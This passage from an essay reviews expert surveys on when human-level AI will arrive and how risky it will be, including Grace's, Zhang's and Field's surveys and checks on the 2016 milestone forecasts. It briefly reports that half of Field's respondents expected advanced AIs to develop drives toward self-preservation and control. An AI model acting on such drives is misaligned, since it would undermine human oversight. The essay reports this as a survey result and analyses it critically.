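The 2019 figure differs from the others. Zhang and colleagues asked most of their respondents about a slightly less capable kind of machine, one that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. This may have made the outcome seem less dramatic. The team concluded that researchers were optimistic, and 11% of respondents were certain that the outcome would be good. Of the 524 people who responded, 214 skipped the forecasting questions, so the results on dates come from only 11% of those invited.

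*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reported that support for safety research had already risen to 68% by 2019. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 can't explain that rise, and support barely changed in the next two surveys. Alexander claimed in 2017 that many real AI researchers supported such research, and by 2019 most respondents did.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 73% thought the same of dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. 35% would have felt most optimistic about humanity's future if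 AI progress slowed down, and 39% if it sped up.

Fifty-five percent also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research. A writer in 2015 could have cited that result to support the objection that real AI researchers were not worried. The 5% figure comes from the same survey, and both findings probably describe the people who answered accurately.

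Surveys by people outside Grace's circle point in a similar direction, though their questions differ. Grace and colleagues report that in 2022 Julian Michael and others asked computational linguistics researchers whether it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. Only 327 of the 6,323 researchers in the target population took part, about 5%. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors by the polling firm Generation Lab, 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic. All of these surveys are consistent with a field in which most people expect things to go well and a large minority see a serious chance of disaster, but none had a response rate high enough to rule out a quite different mix of views.

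### How much the respondents knew

Severin Field surveyed experts about AI safety to learn why they disagreed. He sent the survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses, 87 of which reached the final third. Besides NeurIPS authors, he invited about 100 doctoral students, some 20 of his LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship he belonged to. Field acknowledged that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Because about 90% of those invited did not respond, the share of all invitees who held any given view could be almost anywhere from 0% to 100%.

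About 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the abstract gives 78% and the results give 77%). Academics on their own agreed just as strongly on average, so the safety researchers did not produce this result. But 43% of participants also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want colleagues to take it seriously. The 78% were therefore closer to LeCun's position in 2015 than to Russell's.

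Field also asked how well participants knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation. This claim is central to the argument that a machine could be dangerous without being malicious. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The abstract wrongly reports that only 21% had heard of it. Even for the alignment problem, the general problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, 33% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it.

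Those figures suggest that many survey respondents have not studied the arguments they are judging. Alexander had already complained in 2015 that few researchers seemed to understand the technical work on safety. However, a vocabulary test can exaggerate the problem. In the same survey, 43% were equally unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", a standard term in the theory of machine learning, which does not mean they knew nothing about machine learning. Half of the participants agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so some had met the idea without its name or had worked it out themselves.

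Field found that respondents who knew the safety terms less well tended to worry less, and suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The evidence for this is thin. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a weak correlation, 0.23, with rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. Some of that may come from the safety researchers, who knew the terms and were far more worried than the other respondents. There were probably seven of them, since their published averages are all exact sevenths. People who worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, so the worry may have come before the knowledge.

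Field's own experiment is slight evidence against his explanation. He gave each participant one of four short texts, including an excerpt from Russell on why machines might pursue the wrong goals, and then asked for their opinions again. Opinions barely changed, and he found no significant difference between the texts. If ignorance of the arguments were the main reason for scepticism, reading one of them might have reduced it. But a few minutes with one excerpt may be too little to change someone's mind, and his sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

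## How the experts' forecasts have held up

The essays of 2014–2019 mostly treated the surveyed dates as the best guide available, and as of October 2026 a few of those dates can be checked. The abstract of the 2016 survey paper gives forecasts for six milestones. AI reached two of them by the forecast date, and the other four are not yet due. Researchers have since moved their main forecast almost two decades earlier.

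### The dated milestones of 2016

In their abstract, Grace and colleagues listed six milestones and the year by which respondents' combined forecast gave each an even chance of being reached. The later surveys called a task "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, should it choose to. The standard for an occupation was higher, requiring unaided machines to do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. The table adds the forecast for AI researchers, which the team published by region. It omits many narrower tasks in the survey, such as folding laundry and playing StarCraft. Respondents expected AI to manage many of those within ten years, so their dates have passed too.

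| Milestone | What AI had to do | Even chance by | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Match a fluent amateur | 2024 | On time or early |
| High-school essay | Write a good history essay | 2026 | Early |
| Truck driver | Do the whole job | 2027 | Undecided |
| Retail salesperson | Do the whole job | 2031 | Undecided |
| Bestselling book | Write fiction that makes the New York Times list | 2049 | Undecided |
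| Surgeon | Do the whole job | 2053 | Undecided |
| AI researcher | Do the whole job | 2096 to 2140, depending on region | Undecided |

ChatGPT could write a competent history essay when OpenAI released it in late 2022, more than three years earlier than forecast. Translation is harder to date because it improved gradually, and the comparison with an amateur depends on the language and the text. For widely spoken languages, chatbots could probably match an amateur translator by 2024. Both judgements are based on everyday use of these systems rather than on a test that followed the survey's wording.

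The dates for the other milestones in the table are still ahead, so those milestones could have come early but cannot yet be late. The occupations are demanding enough that an impressive demonstration would not show that a milestone had been reached. A truck that drives itself between two depots on one motorway does not do everything a truck driver does. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of AI systems that carry out research, explains that the same model can beat experts at one task and fail at a neighbouring one. In an experiment the review cites, 758 consultants used a model and did much better on tasks it could handle, but worse on a similarly difficult task that it could not. A job contains both kinds of task, so machines may be able to do most of a job long before they can take it over.

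The bestseller forecast is hard to check because a book's sales also depend on publishers, publicity and whether readers mind that a machine wrote it. A lab could have the ability for years without anyone proving it. The forecast is also less precise than "2049" suggests. Zhang and colleagues gave the 2016 forecast as 2059, probably because they combined the individual answers differently. Their own 2019 survey produced a forecast of 2034.

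The 2016 dates for automating AI research look much too late to many people in the field, though no event has refuted them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees expected AI agents to progress gradually from assistants to autonomous developers, but disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. Field, Douglas and Krueger noted that AI systems had not yet achieved recursive self-improvement, in which each version builds a better successor.

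A year later, the review of AI researchers claimed that existing models could already automate a large part of ordinary theoretical research, the incremental work that fills most journals. It also reported that agents did better on short tasks than on long ones. The reported abilities fall short of the survey's standard, which requires machines to do an AI researcher's entire job unaided. But they are well beyond what respondents who expected a 50% chance of meeting that standard only in the next century might have predicted for the first ten years.

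### What a single event can show

A forecaster who gives a median date, or an even-chance date like those above, thinks the event is as likely to come after that year as before it. If she gives such dates for 100 unrelated events and her probabilities are sound, about 50 of the events will come early and 50 late. A single early or late event is therefore consistent with sound probabilities.

To find out whether the forecast dates are biased, someone has to count early and late arrivals across many milestones, including only those whose dates have passed. AI may already have reached a milestone forecast for 2049, but no one can say that a milestone with that date is late until 2049 has passed. Counting the early arrivals now would make any group of forecasters look too cautious.

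Two of the seven dates in the table have arrived, counting the essay's 2026, and AI met both. If the two outcomes were independent, sound forecasts would produce that result a quarter of the time. But the same advances in language models produced both, so the probability is closer to a half, and the result is little evidence for or against the forecasts. A proper test would also have to score the forecasts for narrower tasks whose dates have passed.

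Respondents to a 2016 survey put a 10% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arriving by 2025. The survey defined HLMI as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI did not arrive by then, but the forecast gave a 90% chance of its not arriving. A sceptic who had put the chance of HLMI by 2025 at only 1% would have given a 99% chance of no HLMI. The outcome therefore favours the sceptic by a factor of 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1, which should barely change anyone's view.

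A yes-or-no score for a single date also doesn't distinguish a forecast that was slightly off from one that was badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the example of an event forecast for 7 July that happens on 14 July. A forecaster who was confident in the earlier date would be marked down, though most people would say she was nearly right. Zhang and colleagues preferred to fit a curve to each person's answers, which avoids the problem by giving a probability for every date.

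### The date for human-level AI since 2016

Katja Grace wrote in her AI Impacts FAQ that the questions in her four surveys were almost entirely identical, so their dates can be compared with each other more directly than with Müller and Bostrom's 2040. The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the survey's main figures.

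| Answers collected | Even chance of HLMI | Years away | Change from the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 2061 | 45 | |
| June–August 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 1 year earlier |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 13 years earlier |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 5 years earlier |

The date moved 19 years in all, and 13 of those, about two thirds, came in the fourteen months between the second and third surveys. In the six years before that it had hardly moved. (Portfolio gives the 2022 date as 2059, which is what adding 37 to 2022 produces, following AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. On that count the jump was 12 years.)

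Portfolio also reports that the predicted wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years to 18, which is true but makes the experts' change of mind look larger than it was. Eight of those 27 years passed between the two forecasts, so the predicted date moved 19 years earlier.

Grace and colleagues found that the fall between 2022 and 2023 was too large to be due to chance. The cause is less clear, because those months included the launch of ChatGPT, two widely publicised letters about AI safety and the first serious government interest in regulation. Respondents may have reacted to the technology, the publicity or both. Their forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. Of 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Most of those tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had little room to move, but the contrast suggests that the general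 mood has more effect on forecasts of distant dates.

Expert forecasts also shifted in both directions. Zhang and colleagues questioned 49 people from the 2016 survey again in 2019, and the group's combined date for HLMI, on the original definition, moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, this could be due to chance, but anyone reading the result in 2019 would have had no reason to predict that forecast dates would later become much earlier.

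The latest figure has its own weaknesses. About 10% of those invited replied, and the team analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people invited by mistake. They thought researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, so a survey taken today might well produce a different date.

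The forecast date still depends on which question is asked. Respondents in December 2024 gave an even chance that machines could do every occupation by 2098, 56 years after their equivalent date for HLMI. The gap has narrowed since 2023, but an essayist could still cite the later date to make human-level AI sound remote.

The revision from 2061 to 2042 shows that researchers in 2024 disagreed with researchers in 2016, not that the earlier forecast was wrong. HLMI has not arrived, so we don't yet know which date is closer. The 2024 respondents had seen far more of the technology, which is a good reason to prefer their date but doesn't guarantee that it is right.

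### Too slow on benchmarks, too fast on jobs

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's April and May 2026 wave. The institute concluded in 2026 that its median expert appeared to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems. This is the best recent sign that experts have been too cautious, because benchmark results arrive within months and are harder to dispute than whether a system is "human-level".

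Many panel members disagree with the median forecast, however. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put it at about 81% or higher and another quarter at about 30% or lower. If the median turns out to be too low, some of the experts will still have been right.

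Other forecasters did better on benchmarks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* compared an earlier set of predictions with what happened in 2025. The combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI. Half of these forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, but a year of accurate predictions about test scores is weak evidence for a prediction about every task people do. Epoch AI's *how well did forecasters predict 2025 ai progress* describes what appears to be the same group. Nearly three quarters claimed some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI above 10%. They were a self-selected group with strong views, so their success isn't evidence that the conference authors Grace surveyed forecast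 well.

Judging by later surveys, the experts of 2016 seem to have been too optimistic about how quickly jobs would be automated. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons, and an earlier date only for AI researchers. People who work on AI had apparently become more impressed by what it could do in their own field and less impressed by what it could do in driving or retail.

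A broader comparison also shows dates moving later, but partly because of how the surveys work. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. The team kept asking about tasks even when they thought AI had already achieved them, and their method cannot give a date in the past. If respondents in 2016 dated a task to 2020 and AI achieved it in 2018, the 2023 survey would still place it in late 2023 or after, and the forecast would count as having slipped even though the task was achieved early. The three occupations are better evidence because their original dates were all after 2023.

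### An old record of failure, and a question that nobody can score

People doubted experts' dates before any of the essays were written. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined decades of published predictions of human-level AI. They found that experts contradicted one another, and that their dates looked much like those of non-experts and those of predictions that had already failed. People who wrote about AI risk, including Muehlhauser, knew of this poor record. Müller and Bostrom had warned that such predictions tend to fall about 25 years ahead. The date in the 2023 survey was close to that, at 24 years ahead, as was the date in the next survey, at 18. These forecasts could still be right, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that the newest one is.

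Forecasts that rely on explicit models instead of opinion were not obviously better. The even-chance dates in those listed by Grace and colleagues run from 2052 to beyond the year 3000. Grace argues that policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than a decision-maker's own unstated guesses. She also calls the surveys' forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. Urban and Alexander could have included that caveat in a sentence without losing their argument.

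All of this evidence concerns what AI can do and when, so it has very little bearing on the median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome in the 2016 survey, or the mean 18% chance of existential catastrophe in Müller and Bostrom's. Respondents gave those figures on the assumption that HLMI exists. It does not exist yet, so ten years without a catastrophe count neither for nor against them. Even if HLMI came and humanity flourished, that would do little to show whether 5% or 0.1% had been the better estimate, because both forecasts made a good outcome likely.

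In the December 2024 survey, researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier on the same question, and the mean was about 18%. Researchers who had underestimated how fast AI would improve may reasonably have become less sure of their other judgements. But underestimating how soon AI would write essays and pass benchmarks is not evidence that they also underestimated the risk of extinction, because faster progress could bring better methods of control sooner, as well as the danger.

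A good forecasting record on other subjects also doesn't settle whether forecasts about AI risk are reliable. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and others, who in 2022 asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The superforecasters built that record on questions that were resolved soon enough to be scored.
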